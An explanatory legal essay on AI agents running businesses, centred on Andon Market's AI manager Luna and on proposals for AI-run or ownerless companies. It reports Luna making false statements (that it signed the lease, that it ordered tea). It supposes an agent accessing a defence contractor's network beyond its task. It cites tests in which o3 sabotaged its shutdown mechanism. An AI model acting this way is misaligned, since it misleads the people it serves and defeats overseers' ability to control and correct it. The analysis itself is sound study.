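Andon Market's checkout is an example of the second. Customers tell Luna over a corded phone what they are buying, and Luna creates the transaction on an iPad that takes card payments, according to NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?* The first customer, Petr Lebedev, asked for a discount on a book because he might make a video about the shop, and Luna let him take a sweatshirt worth about $70. Andon Labs could not have demanded the sweatshirt back just because nobody there knew about the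 bargain.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule for interstate and foreign commerce, which fills most of the gap in New York. A court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because software helped to form it, provided the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". If Ruth's LLC uses an AI agent to buy cameras, the LLC is that person, but if an agent acts for nobody, the statute doesn't supply a party to the contract.

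Both statutes only remove an objection to contracts made through software. The parties still need an offer, an acceptance and whatever else ordinary contract law requires. The state Act applies only if both sides have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer this from their conduct. Neither statute requires anyone to do business with software, so a supplier can insist on speaking to a human.

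The 1999 Act was written with simple, preset programs in mind, but its comments mention future software able to "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and suggest that courts could read the definition of an electronic agent to include it.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts model commercial laws, has since dealt with such software directly. It adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 (UN Information Service, 2024). The model law is the newest of six texts on electronic commerce, dating back to 1996, that UNCITRAL (2026) lists in a review of its work. Kern argues in *From Code to Consent* that the older texts don't deal adequately with AI's autonomy, and national laws have filled the gap in different ways.

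UNCITRAL's Model Law applies to any computer system that can act without a human having to review or intervene. The system may be "deterministic or non-deterministic", so the law covers an AI agent that might respond differently to the same offer on two occasions. Under the Model Law (UNCITRAL, 2025), the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing the system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. A model law has no force until a country enacts it, but the result under this one is much the same as under American law.

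### When the software agrees to something foolish

Sam, the employee in an earlier example, could bind Ruth's LLC to a $2,000 order despite his private $500 limit, because Ruth had introduced him as head of purchasing. An AI agent has no authority in that sense. Under section 9 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an electronic signature binds a person if it was that person's act, and the drafters' comments extend this to acts of the person's software. If Ruth had given an AI agent the $500 limit and it placed the $2,000 order anyway, the LLC would probably still have to pay. The result would be different if the supplier knew about the limit, or if a thief had stolen the LLC's password and placed the order.

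Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told NBC News that Luna had "full financial autonomy" up to about $100,000, although the same report says staff still approve significant purchases. If Luna placed a large order for candles without asking, Andon Labs would probably owe the money, because the supplier couldn't have seen either rule. A limit on the card therefore protects the company better than an instruction to Luna does.

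The Act has a special rule on mistakes that protects only humans. Suppose a customer means to order 10 candles from an online shop run by software and types 100. She can cancel if the software gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, as long as she reports it promptly, deals with the goods as the seller reasonably instructs and hasn't benefited from them. The seller can't remove this right in its terms and conditions. Most online shops give customers that chance by showing the order before payment, and Andon Market's iPad probably does too.

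A business whose own software makes the mistake has to rely on ordinary contract law. A court may release the business from the deal if the other side knew or should have known about the mistake, or if enforcing it would be grossly unfair, but usually not because the price was bad. This leaves open whose knowledge counts when two programs made the contract.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered whose knowledge counts when software makes a contract. B2C2 traded cryptocurrency with a program whose programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether in case market data ran out. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine's exchange cut off the data, and the program sold ether at about 250 times the market price to customers whose positions the exchange was closing automatically. Quoine reversed the trades, and the court held that doing so broke its contract with B2C2.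 On the defence of mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer had known and believed up to the moment of the trades, and found that he had not set the price to exploit someone else's error.

That approach works for a program that follows fixed rules, because the programmer chose the price, but nobody at Anthropic or Andon Labs chose what Luna pays for candles. An optional rule in the Model Law fits AI agents better. The other party can't rely on an automated act if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. If a supplier talked an AI agent into paying $900 for a $9 candle, a court could ask what Ruth might reasonably have expected and what the supplier knew or should have known, without having to decide what the software "knew".

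False statements are a separate risk. Luna told an NBC News reporter by phone that it had ordered tea from a particular vendor, then admitted by email that the shop doesn't sell tea. If a customer had relied on a statement like that when paying for something, Andon Labs might well have been liable, as Air Canada was for what its chatbot told a customer.

Many businesses dealt with Luna without difficulty. It bought internet service from AT&T and a security system from ADT, and signed the shop up for rubbish collection. But the artist who painted the shop's mural told NBC News that the job "felt a bit like a scam" until they confronted Luna and learned that it was an AI. The artist still finished the mural. Some of Luna's success may have depended on people not knowing it was an AI.

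### What a landlord asks for

Luna told NBC News by email that its work included "signing the lease", which was untrue. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). In Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, the co-founder Axel Backlund says he and Petersson signed it. They presumably signed for the company, which would make Andon Labs the tenant.

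Leah Stamm, the Andon Labs employee who helped Luna set up the shop, told NBC News that a human had to do it because some of these documents require "a wet signature and a notary". This is probably not quite right about the lease. California requires a lease of more than a year to be in writing and signed, but an electronic signature is ordinarily enough, and the lease is valid without a notary. A notary is needed to record a lease with the county, and some other states require one for longer leases. The landlord may have insisted on an ink signature, as any landlord is free to do.

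The larger obstacle is money. Rent over the three years comes to $270,000, and Luna's entire budget would have covered about 13 months of it. If the tenant had been a new LLC with $100,000 and no other assets, the landlord would have relied on the shop's future profits for most of the rent. In August, Stan reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) that the shop had made sales but no profit.

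A landlord can't learn much from the accounts of a company formed last month. The landlord will typically ask for the certificate of formation and proof of who may sign, then for the owner's personal tax returns and bank statements, a deposit, evidence of insurance and a personal guarantee. The guarantee puts the owner's savings at risk and gives the owner a reason not to abandon the lease if the business does badly.

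Guarantees are negotiable. Some cover only a year's rent, or lapse after the tenant has paid on time for a few years. In New York, a common version ends once the tenant has moved out, returned the keys and paid the rent up to that date. A landlord may also accept a larger deposit, or a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the tenant doesn't.

An AI agent could negotiate any of these terms, but it could not be the guarantor, because it owns nothing that the landlord could claim. A parent company could guarantee the lease instead. The barrier is mainly financial, since an AI-run company with plenty of cash could probably rent a shop without a human guarantor by paying a year or two in advance. Andon Labs, which according to AI Engineer dates from 2023 and has been through the start-up programme Y Combinator, had an easier task than a new LLC would have. Nobody seems to have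 published its lease, so it is unclear whether the founders guaranteed it.

Luna needed help with signing, and Petersson told Business Insider, in remarks that SFist quotes, that it also "sometimes struggled" with permits.

A business that sells only online can avoid most of this by renting a virtual office. The contract is usually for a service or a licence, paid monthly by card, and gives the customer no space of its own, so the provider has little reason to ask for a guarantee. But a virtual office replaces only the address and the reception desk, so Ruth would still need somewhere to keep her cameras. She could pay a warehouse firm to store and post them, again under a service contract instead of a lease. Andon Market could not have avoided a lease this way, because Luna's instructions were to open a physical shop.

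### What an employer has to do

Luna ran the hiring at Andon Market. It wrote the advertisement, rejected many of the more than 100 applicants and interviewed about 20 people over Google Meet with its camera off, according to NBC News. It hired two of them. But their legal employer is Andon Labs. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company guarantees their pay and legal protections. If they weren't paid, the workers could claim against a company that has money besides the shop's takings.

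The table shows an American employer's main duties. An employer of record is a firm that legally employs staff who do their daily work for a client.

| Duty | What an AI agent can do | Where a human comes in | With an employer of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll tax | Calculate it, prepare the returns and schedule payments | Signing the returns under penalty of perjury | The firm pays and files |
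| Right to work | Send the form and track deadlines | Examining the documents and signing | The firm is responsible, but someone must still examine the documents |
| Workers' compensation | Compare and buy policies | Little, beyond what the insurer asks for | The firm's policy usually covers the staff |
| Safety | Write rules and keep records | Inspecting the premises and fixing hazards | Mostly stays with the client |

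Checking an employee's right to work is the clearest example of a task that needs a human. Every American employer must complete Form I-9 for each new employee. Within three business days of the employee's first day, someone acting for the employer must examine original documents, such as a passport, with the employee present, and attest under penalty of perjury that they look genuine. Since August 2023, employers enrolled in E-Verify, the government's online checking system, have been able to do this by live video instead. The employer can appoint almost anyone to do the check, including a neighbour. An AI agent could therefore arrange it, but the employer is liable for that person's mistakes.

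A company's owner can be personally liable for its unpaid payroll tax. An employer deducts income tax and the employee's share of Social Security and Medicare from wages, and holds that money for the government. If the company spends it on something else, the IRS can recover the full amount from any responsible person who wilfully failed to pay it over. A responsible person is usually someone with the power to decide which bills the company pays. Suppose Ruth leaves the accounts to an AI agent, which pays the camera suppliers first and runs out of money for the tax. She might not be liable if she had no idea, but her LLC would not protect her if she saw the warnings and ignored them.

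Workers' compensation insurance pays employees who are hurt at work, whoever was at fault. California requires employers to have it from their first employee, and going without it is a crime. The policy is fairly easy to buy online, but keeping a workplace safe takes more physical work. California also requires almost every employer to inspect the workplace regularly and to have a written injury-prevention programme that names who is responsible for it. Luna can look at still images from a security camera, which might show a blocked exit but not a loose shelf bracket.

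Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm with an AI manager, and Petersson told Lichtenberg that it had passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. This is only modest evidence that regulators will accept such a workplace, because the inspectors presumably assessed the conditions and the employer's compliance, and a café can meet those standards whether its manager is a person or an AI. Lichtenberg overstates the case in describing these businesses as having no "single human decision-maker", at least for the San Francisco shop, where humans approved large purchases.

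### Paying somebody else to be the employer

An employer of record could take over much of this work for an AI-run company. It hires the worker, runs the payroll and provides the insurance, while the client pays an invoice and directs the worker. A payroll service is cheaper but handles only the calculations and filings, and the client normally remains liable if the tax goes unpaid.

The client keeps some of an employer's duties. It controls the premises, so it has to keep them safe, and a court may treat it as a joint employer if it decides whom to hire, what hours they work and when to dismiss them. An AI agent that made those decisions for Ruth's LLC would create the evidence a worker needed to sue the LLC as well. Using an employer of record moves the human signatures to another company, and Ruth's LLC has to pass that company's checks on its identity and ability to pay.

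A company can also hire independent contractors, who pay their own taxes and usually carry their own insurance. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless certain conditions are met, including that the work is outside the hiring company's usual business. The muralist was probably a contractor, since gift shops don't usually paint walls, but the shop assistants could not have been, because looking after customers is part of a shop's usual business.

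### The dismissal in August

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired one of the shop's three workers, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to Stan, Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and humans at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

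Other accounts give Luna a larger role. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Luna followed the proper process and informed the worker. Luna had written in *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post from the shop's second week, that it could "technically" fire people. But Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026) reports that Luna thought the news should come in a conversation, and therefore from a human, which supports Stan's version. According to an earlier SFist headline, which Barmann links to, Luna was paying female employees less. If that was accurate, Andon Labs, as the employer, could have faced an equal-pay claim.

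Only Andon Labs could end the worker's contract, whoever made the decision. Employers in California can ordinarily dismiss employees without a reason, so the lateness was more than enough, but they can't dismiss someone for an unlawful reason such as race or disability, even if software makes the decision. The No Robot Bosses Act of 2024, a federal bill that *From Hire to Fire* discusses, would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems for such decisions. Human review at Andon Labs was sensible but not legally required. Since October 2025, California's discrimination rules have required employers to keep data from automated employment decisions for four years, so a worker who sued could ask to see what Luna wrote and what the humans changed.

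## Can a company exist with no human owner or manager under current law?

Andon Labs has human founders who can overrule Luna or switch it off. Whether a company could exist without such people is unsettled, and as of December 2026 no court appears to have ruled on one that did. The best candidate is an American LLC, which needs no human manager because another company can manage it. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that an LLC can also continue with no owner while software makes its decisions. His argument is fairly strong under the uniform act that more than 20 states have used as a model, and weaker in Delaware. A Delaware corporation can't work this way, because its directors must be human.

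### Bayern's argument

The idea began with Bitcoin, which lets a program receive and spend money without a bank account in anyone's name (Bayern, 2014, *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*). Bayern suggested that a program could run a network of vending machines, pay people to restock them, and charge less because no owner was taking a profit. But the program couldn't own the machines because it isn't a legal person. Bayern proposed the zero-member LLC to solve this problem, and compared it to a nonprofit organisation that needs very little human oversight.

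Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the method in four steps. If Ruth wanted her camera shop to run itself for good, she would do the following:

1. Form an LLC and become its only member.
2. Adopt an operating agreement under which the LLC acts as the software determines.
3. Transfer to the LLC the equipment that runs the software, and any rights in the code that could get in its way.
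4. Withdraw, leaving the LLC with no members.

The third step prevents Ruth from controlling the shop through the computer under her desk. This step would be hard to complete for an AI agent like Luna, which runs on a model owned by Anthropic. Ruth's LLC would be an Anthropic customer and could lose access like any other. The LLC would be more independent if it used a model that anyone can download.

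The second step depends on Bayern's premise, in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017), that agreements are "isomorphic with algorithms", meaning that the two have the same structure. Both can specify what happens in each situation, so an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to whatever state a program is in. Businesses already rely on this in a small way. An operating agreement can require a company to pay its owners whatever a complicated formula produces, and the owners can enforce the result even if no human follows the calculation. Bayern reasons that an agreement could equally require the company to buy whatever the software chooses.

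The software doesn't have to be intelligent for this to work, but a court has to be able to verify its output. An AI agent's saved instructions would probably meet that test. Bayern considers an objection, drawn from Lauren Scholz's work, that an agreement to do whatever software decides may be too vague to enforce. He answers that courts enforce much vaguer agreements and that a drafter can make this one as precise as necessary.

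### What happens when the last member leaves

Most of the dispute concerns the fourth step. Many states model their laws on the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Limited Liability Company Act* (2014). In Utah's version, the Utah Code's *Events causing dissolution*, an LLC dissolves after "90 consecutive days during which the limited liability company has no members", unless the people entitled to most of its payouts agree to admit a new member and that person joins. Iowa's version, in the Iowa Legislature's *Events causing dissolution*, starts the 90 days only after the company has had at least one member and then has none.

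Bayern argues that Ruth's operating agreement can override the 90-day rule. The uniform act's section on operating agreements, which KEYTLaw's *Operating Agreement; Scope, Function, and Limitations* reproduces for Arizona, allows an agreement to contain "any provision that is not contrary to law". Where the two conflict, the agreement overrides the act, except for a list of rules that it cannot change. Arkansas's version of the list, which the legal database Counsel Stack publishes, includes the cause of dissolution numbered (a)(4), which covers court orders, but not (a)(3), the 90-day rule.

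In 2014 Bayern acknowledged that this might be an oversight. The drafters' later comment makes that less likely, because it describes the causes of dissolution as default rules, except for dissolution by a court or by the state. The drafters may still have had a much more ordinary situation in mind, like Bayern's example of a family LLC in which both parents have died and the children have 30 days to decide whether to take over. Such a family might well want longer than 90 days, which is a good reason to let the agreement change the limit, but it expects the LLC to have a member again.

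New York law supports the argument less than it first appears to, because it doesn't clearly let an LLC plan never to have another member. Bayern's *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* cites the state's rule that an LLC can last without members for 180 days "or such other period" as its operating agreement provides. But under the full section, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. Limited Liability Company Law Section 701*, the company avoids dissolution if, within that time, the last member's legal representative agrees to continue it and to admit a member. A longer period in the operating agreement therefore gives the company more time to bring in a successor.

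Delaware's rule has the same difficulty. The Delaware Code's *§ 18-801. Dissolution* gives an LLC perpetual existence unless its agreement sets an end date, but the company must wind up if "at any time there are no members". The exceptions require somebody to become a member within 90 days or another period the agreement sets. Under a separate provision, quoted in FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 6. Commerce and Trade § 18-801. Dissolution*, a member's death or resignation doesn't itself dissolve the company, but this helps only while another member remains.

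The wording elsewhere in the section also counts against Bayern's reading. The rule on dissolution by a members' vote begins "Unless otherwise provided in a limited liability company agreement", but the rule on having no members does not. This suggests that an agreement can lengthen the waiting period but can't remove the requirement. Delaware's declared policy of giving "maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract" supports Bayern. A bold lawyer might rely on it to set the period at 500 years, and a court would then have to decide whether Ruth's company was really waiting for a new member.

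Virginia may be the most promising state for a company with no human owner. According to Bayern's 2019 essay, Virginia's statute expressly allows an LLC to begin without members and sets no default limit on how long it can remain without them.

### Would a court accept it?

Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, argues that courts would refuse to recognise a company with no human owner or manager. New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so Scherer concludes, in a sentence that Bayern quotes, that "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless". The statute also refers to management by members or managers and uses "him or her" for a manager, which Scherer takes as a sign that the legislature expected humans to be in control. He argues more broadly that a company answerable to no human is an absurd result, and that courts would not read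 the statutes to allow it.

Bayern answers the textual objections well. New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and the same statute provides for a period without members. The pronouns are weak evidence, because companies have managed other companies for decades. The uniform act defines a member-managed LLC as any LLC that isn't manager-managed, so even an LLC with no members fits the definition.

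He also points to "shelf" companies, which lawyers form in advance and keep until a client needs one. The uniform act lets such an LLC exist before it has any members, and Minnesota's law provides for it to have an operating agreement at that stage. But a shelf company normally does no business until it has an owner, so it is a weak precedent for a shop that trades indefinitely without one. Bayern accepts that the two are different, but replies that most of Scherer's technical arguments would rule out both.

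Bayern also replies that dissolution doesn't end a company at once but begins a period of winding up, which can last for years. During that time the company can still own property and go to court, and people who aren't members can run it. Scherer had relied on a 1934 New York decision that described dissolution as "utter extinction", but the state's highest court reversed it the following year. Bayern is right about the law, but it would do little for Ruth's shop, because a company that is winding up is supposed to settle its affairs, not open a second branch. Burri, in *How to Bestow Legal Personality on Your Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether an entrepreneur should be able to prolong this period just to keep an AI's company alive.

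Bayern answers the charge of absurdity by arguing that a court would face the question only in a specific dispute. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover that a robot controls the LLC. It is hard to see what claim they would bring, or why the seller should recover the house and also keep the price. By the time anyone sued an online business of this kind, it might have made millions of transactions.

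That is a strong argument against undoing the sale but a weaker one against closing the company. A court could let the sale stand and order the LLC to sell the house, pay its creditors and shut down. Bayern accepts that the state and other eligible parties could seek dissolution. Former members might have a motive to seek it, because the uniform act's default rule gives them a share of whatever is left over. Ruth's heirs could be the first to argue that her self-running shop was never valid, unless the operating agreement had denied them that share.

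### A thousand owners with no power

Bayern also asks whether an LLC with no members differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously. In his longer example, an LLC has 1,000 members, chosen largely at random and each paid a small sum to join. Any new business decision or change to the operating agreement needs the approval of 990 members. The organisers pay 20 members to always vote no, although 11 would be enough to block any proposal. The LLC therefore has owners, but they cannot overrule the software. Four friends could get much the same result by requiring unanimity and promising one another not to interfere.

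This is probably Bayern's most persuasive point. LLC law expressly favours freedom of contract, and a judge who wanted to forbid the ownerless company would have to explain why the one with 1,000 members is acceptable. The judge could answer, though perhaps not very satisfyingly, that the 1,000 members are people whom a court can find and question. Under the uniform act, any one of them can also ask a court to dissolve a company that can't practicably carry on under its operating agreement, and the agreement cannot remove that power. Courts rarely use it, and they might see no deadlock in a business that software was running smoothly. But the members could also be persuaded to change their minds, which is impossible in a company that has none.

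Courts have before now let a company continue with fewer members than it needed to form. *The Limited Liability Entrepreneur* (Löhnig, 2026) describes how German business owners got round a rule that a limited company, or GmbH, needed at least two founders. A straw man signed the papers and immediately assigned his share to the real owner. In 1908 Germany's Imperial Court of Justice held that a company survived when one person acquired all its shares. An earlier decision had reasoned that a company needed several shareholders to form but not to continue, and that no provision in the law dissolved a company left with one. German law didn't let one person form a GmbH openly until 1980. At least half of GmbHs now have a single owner.

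Bayern makes a similar historical argument about American companies. Under the German court's reasoning, a company with no owner seems only slightly different from a company with one, but the court relied on the statute's silence, while American LLC acts have a rule for a company with no members. The German company also still had an owner who could make decisions for it. Other countries treated single-owner companies differently. France adopted its version of the GmbH in 1925, and until the legislature softened the rule in 1966, such a company dissolved immediately if one person came to hold all the shares.

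Bayern's reply to Scherer concerns only what the statutes allow. He defers the question of what they should allow, though he quotes the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki's warning that human survival may depend on rejecting Bayern's premises.

### Two companies that own each other

Bayern has a fallback in case a court insists that every LLC have a member. Ruth could form two companies, Camera LLC and Lens LLC, each with an operating agreement that puts software in charge. She would make each company a member of the other and then withdraw from both. Each would still have one member, so the 90-day period would never begin.

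Corporate law has long guarded against abuse of circular ownership. Delaware bars a corporation from voting its own shares, including those held through a company it controls, because directors could otherwise use those votes to stay in power. LLC statutes typically have no equivalent rule, and neither of Ruth's companies would need to vote anyway, because the software already makes the decisions.

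Having two LLCs own each other is a better plan than forming an LLC with no members, at least on paper. It satisfies Delaware's definition of an LLC, which requires at least one member. To reject the arrangement, a court would have to hold that two companies that own each other have no owner. A founder could make a challenge even harder by forming the companies in different states.

In 2014 Bayern wrote that a zero-member LLC could open a bank account, but the IRS and a bank would ask for a human, and neither plan includes one. Ruth's companies might have to deal only in cryptocurrency.

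Bayern adds that organisers could lie by naming a member who has no real role. The operating agreement is private, so few people would find out. That may well be true, but it shows only that the law is hard to enforce, not that it permits the arrangement.

### Why one state could be enough

Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about its internal organisation, such as who its members are and who may manage it. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), the Supreme Court explained that only one state should have authority over these matters. If Virginia accepted Ruth's ownerless LLC, an Ohio court would ordinarily accept it too, even if Ohio would not have let her form it there.

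This is why Bayern's argument needs only one permissive state. Gervais and Nay, who also wrote about this in *Science* in 2023, reach the same conclusion and suggest that such a company could operate throughout the United States and possibly the world. In *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, Reyes (2021) reports that several states have changed their laws to accommodate businesses run by code. Vermont, for example, allows an LLC to use blockchain technology for its governance.

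The doctrine wouldn't stop Ohio from taxing Ruth's company, refusing it a licence, or holding it liable for a faulty charger. The company would ordinarily have to register there, although often the main penalty for not registering is that it can't sue in the state's courts until it does. A state legislature could probably also write an exception to the doctrine for companies run by software, within constitutional limits, since the doctrine is mainly a rule about which state's law to apply.

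Recognition abroad is much less certain. Burri doubts that other countries would automatically accept a familiar type of company used in such a new way. An American LLC can do business in Germany, but German courts have had no reason to decide how to treat one that has no owner.

Gervais and Nay propose building respect for the law into the software by training AI systems on legal materials, with lawyers correcting their answers, and using separate AI systems to check that a company complies. They also expect insurance to help, because most businesses require their partners to have it, and an AI agent that had to keep its company insured would have a reason to follow the law. That incentive depends on the agent having a goal that requires the company to survive. An agent told to make as much money as possible within a week might break the law even if that prevented the company from renewing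 its policy.

### Corporations and other countries

Corporations are less flexible than LLCs. Delaware requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person, and so does the Model Business Corporation Act, which many other states follow. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* supports keeping this distinction and proposes allowing AI managers only in private firms that aren't corporations, because corporations tend to be larger and their failures can do more harm.

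*Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, Burri and colleagues, 2017) compares American law with British, German and Swiss law. The table shows its findings alongside the American rules.

| Type of company | Can it continue without owners? | Must a human manage or oversee it? |
|---|---|---|
| LLC under the uniform act | For 90 days, or perhaps indefinitely if the agreement says so | No |
| Delaware LLC | Only while waiting for a new member, on the more natural reading | No |
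| Delaware corporation | Doubtful | Yes, at least one director |
| British company | Not examined in the study | Yes, at least one director |
| British limited liability partnership | Perhaps for a time | No |
| German GmbH | Only temporarily, on the prevailing view | Yes, every managing director |
| Swiss corporation or GmbH | No | Yes, at least one |
| Swiss foundation | Yes, it never has any | Yes, normally at least three trustees |

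Britain's most promising form is the limited liability partnership, or LLP. It needs two members, but both can be companies, and it doesn't need a board. The members could agree that software will decide what the LLP does. If they were British companies, each would need a human director, so people would still manage the LLP's members.

The study also considers what would happen if both members withdrew at the same time. A member who lets an LLP carry on for more than six months with fewer than two members can be personally liable for its debts, but that rule would not apply here because no member would remain. The LLP would not end automatically. It would probably not last, though, because a creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and the registrar could eventually strike it off because it would have no members to authenticate its accounts. Bayern and colleagues call the idea speculative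 and knew of no litigation about it. They wrote before Britain introduced its identity checks in 2025.

German lawyers have argued about the *Kein-Mann-GmbH*, a limited company with no members, since 1915. It can arise if a company acquires all its own shares, or inherits them from its only owner. Some scholars think such a company is impossible and others think it can last, but most accept it only until the company dissolves. A main objection is that a company with no members has no body that can make decisions. Bayern and colleagues observe that software could now supply one, which weakens the objection considerably. German law would still require the company's managing directors to be human.

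A Swiss foundation avoids the ownership problem because it is a fund dedicated to a purpose and has no members. Ruth could probably set one up to run a free online archive of camera manuals and let software do the work. She would normally need three human trustees, though, and a public authority would supervise the foundation permanently. The archive would also have to benefit someone, so a foundation that existed only to keep an AI agent running might not qualify.

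Even where the law requires a human director, that person doesn't necessarily make the decisions. The study describes a Swiss corporation whose director leaves everything to software, in return for a shareholder's promise to cover any claims against her. The company's deals would still be valid, but Swiss courts might not consider this lawful delegation. They could then hold her liable for the software's decisions as if they were her own, and she would have to pay whatever the shareholder couldn't.

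## Would a special legal form make AI agents easier to hold to account?

A special legal form would probably make it easier to find the human who owns an AI agent that has caused harm. It would do less to get the victim paid, unless the law also required the new entity to hold money or insurance. Delaware's draft AIC is one such form. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes the most detailed academic proposal, an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, that humans would own and AI agents would run. Unlike Bayern's ownerless LLC, which could leave a court with no human to find, every A-corp would have to name one.

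### Which AI did it?

Arbel and colleagues begin with an imaginary household in 2030, where a user accepts Claude's offer to speed up the home internet connection. Claude creates 17 copies of itself, which consult another company's model and send small open-source agents to examine nearby routers. Those agents consult an outside network-mapping service called MeshBoost. Three months later the FBI visits, because the household's network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The logs contain the name of an AI agent that nobody recognises, and the open-source agents no longer exist.

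A court can't decide whether the user or the companies that made the models were careless until it knows which software acted, and for whom. This requires connecting each action by an AI agent to a human who can be investigated or sued, which Arbel and colleagues call the thin identity problem. Banks face a similar task when they check who their customers are, but it is harder with AI agents because copying an agent is far easier than stealing an identity or forming a company. Even honest users have a reason to prefer software that nobody can trace back to them.

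The thick identity problem concerns the AI agents themselves. To solve it, the law would have to divide them into lasting units, each with its own coherent set of goals, and penalise the right one. Arbel and colleagues think this is necessary because there are limits to what can be achieved by holding humans liable for what AI agents do. If a Walmart employee attacked somebody and only Walmart were liable, the employee, who was best placed to prevent the attack, would have no legal reason to hold back. Similarly, even a careful user often can't predict what an AI agent will do, and checking its every step would defeat the purpose of delegating the work.

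A penalty also has to fall on the right target. Arbel and colleagues imagine twins, Anna and Betty, in a town where Anna gets the blame for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about her sister, punishing Anna won't stop her. If the twins are content as long as one of them gets her way, Anna will confess so that Betty can carry on. Copies of an AI agent could behave like the twins in either case, and an outsider would struggle to tell which.

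For this to work, an AI agent only has to behave differently when the consequences of an action change. It doesn't have to be conscious or fear punishment. Arbel and colleagues point out that AI agents already look for another route when a tool is slow or missing, and they have built an online simulation in which language models adjust to different legal penalties. This is reasonable evidence that AI agents can respond to a penalty they know about, but weaker evidence about how they would respond to real lawsuits, which may arrive months after an agent has finished its task.

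### How an A-corp would work

Like an LLC, an A-corp could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Its founder would have to disclose who owned it, and a later sale would take effect only once it was publicly recorded, as with land. Ruth's Delaware LLC faces neither requirement.

The owner would give an AI agent acting as manager a private key, a secret code for making digital signatures. With the key, the manager could spend the company's money, agree to contracts and settle lawsuits. It could also issue tokens that give other AI agents more limited permissions. One token might let an agent inspect a router's settings but not change them, and another might let an agent spend up to $100.

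A public registry would store the information needed to check these signatures and could list what each AI agent had permission to do. A supplier's software could then confirm within a fraction of a second that an order came from the A-corp and was within the agent's limits. If a registry like this had listed the $500 limit that Ruth set for Sam, his $2,000 order for lenses would have failed.

The law would treat anything an AI agent did with valid credentials as the A-corp's own act. Because the agent would have no separate legal existence, the A-corp could not avoid liability by showing that the agent acted outside its job, as an ordinary employer sometimes can with an employee.

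Under the reverse rule, an act without the A-corp's digital certificate is not legally the company's act. This works for a sale or a bank transfer, where somebody can ask for the certificate, but it causes difficulty where nobody can. The AI agent that broke into the defence contractor's network didn't need to identify itself, because a router with a factory-set password doesn't require a certificate. The same difficulty arises when a delivery drone hits a pedestrian, who has no chance to check for one.

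Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary use of A-corps would not be enough. Some AI agents would lie, some customers would prefer anonymity, and others would avoid asking questions. They therefore want the law eventually to require AI agents that take significant public actions to work through A-corps, and businesses to check that they do. A business that did not check might share liability for the harm. This would make it harder for an unregistered AI agent to buy things. It would help victims of a break-in or an accident less, though investigators might still trace the agent through whoever sold it computing power.

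The proposal sets no minimum for an A-corp's assets. Arbel and colleagues expect businesses to refuse large deals with a company that could not pay for its mistakes. They also keep limited liability as the default, partly to encourage people to use the form.

### Why its AI agents might guard the money

An AI agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal. Arbel and colleagues call this the resource constraint thesis. An A-corp would own both, so a court that took its assets would make it harder for the AI agents inside it to achieve their goals. The agents would therefore have a reason to avoid lawsuits even if they had been trained to give the law no weight.

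The manager would also have a reason to be careful with the key. Suppose one copy of Claude manages an A-corp and has been told to book a flight to Istanbul. A second copy, told to book one to Copenhagen, asks for access to the company's money. If the manager handed over the key at once, the second copy could spend all the money on a ticket to Copenhagen. The manager might instead let it compare the prices of cars to the airport first, then give it wider powers if it proved trustworthy.

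Some managers would choose badly, and their companies would fail as the AI agents competed to spend the money. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to be those whose most powerful AI agents share the same goals. Each A-corp would act more or less as a single agent, so officials would not have to work out how many copies were inside it. This is how they propose to solve the thick identity problem.

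The argument gives a plausible reason for A-corps to become well organised, but a well-organised company can still break the law. If its AI agents cooperated perfectly in a fraud that nobody detected, the company would survive and probably grow. The courts would still have to catch enough wrongdoing to make crime unprofitable, as they do with companies run by people.

An AI agent also has little incentive to build up the company's assets if Ruth can withdraw them whenever she likes. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that owners of successful A-corps might pay their AI agents a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the money on their own goals, but Ruth might see no reason to do so.

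It also matters whether an AI agent cares about copies of itself in other companies. If a copy elsewhere could pursue the same goal, losing one A-corp would be a small setback. Arbel and colleagues cite tests of OpenAI's o3 and other models by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour. o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models care about their copies. But being told this also made the shutdown sound more final, which could explain the result equally well.

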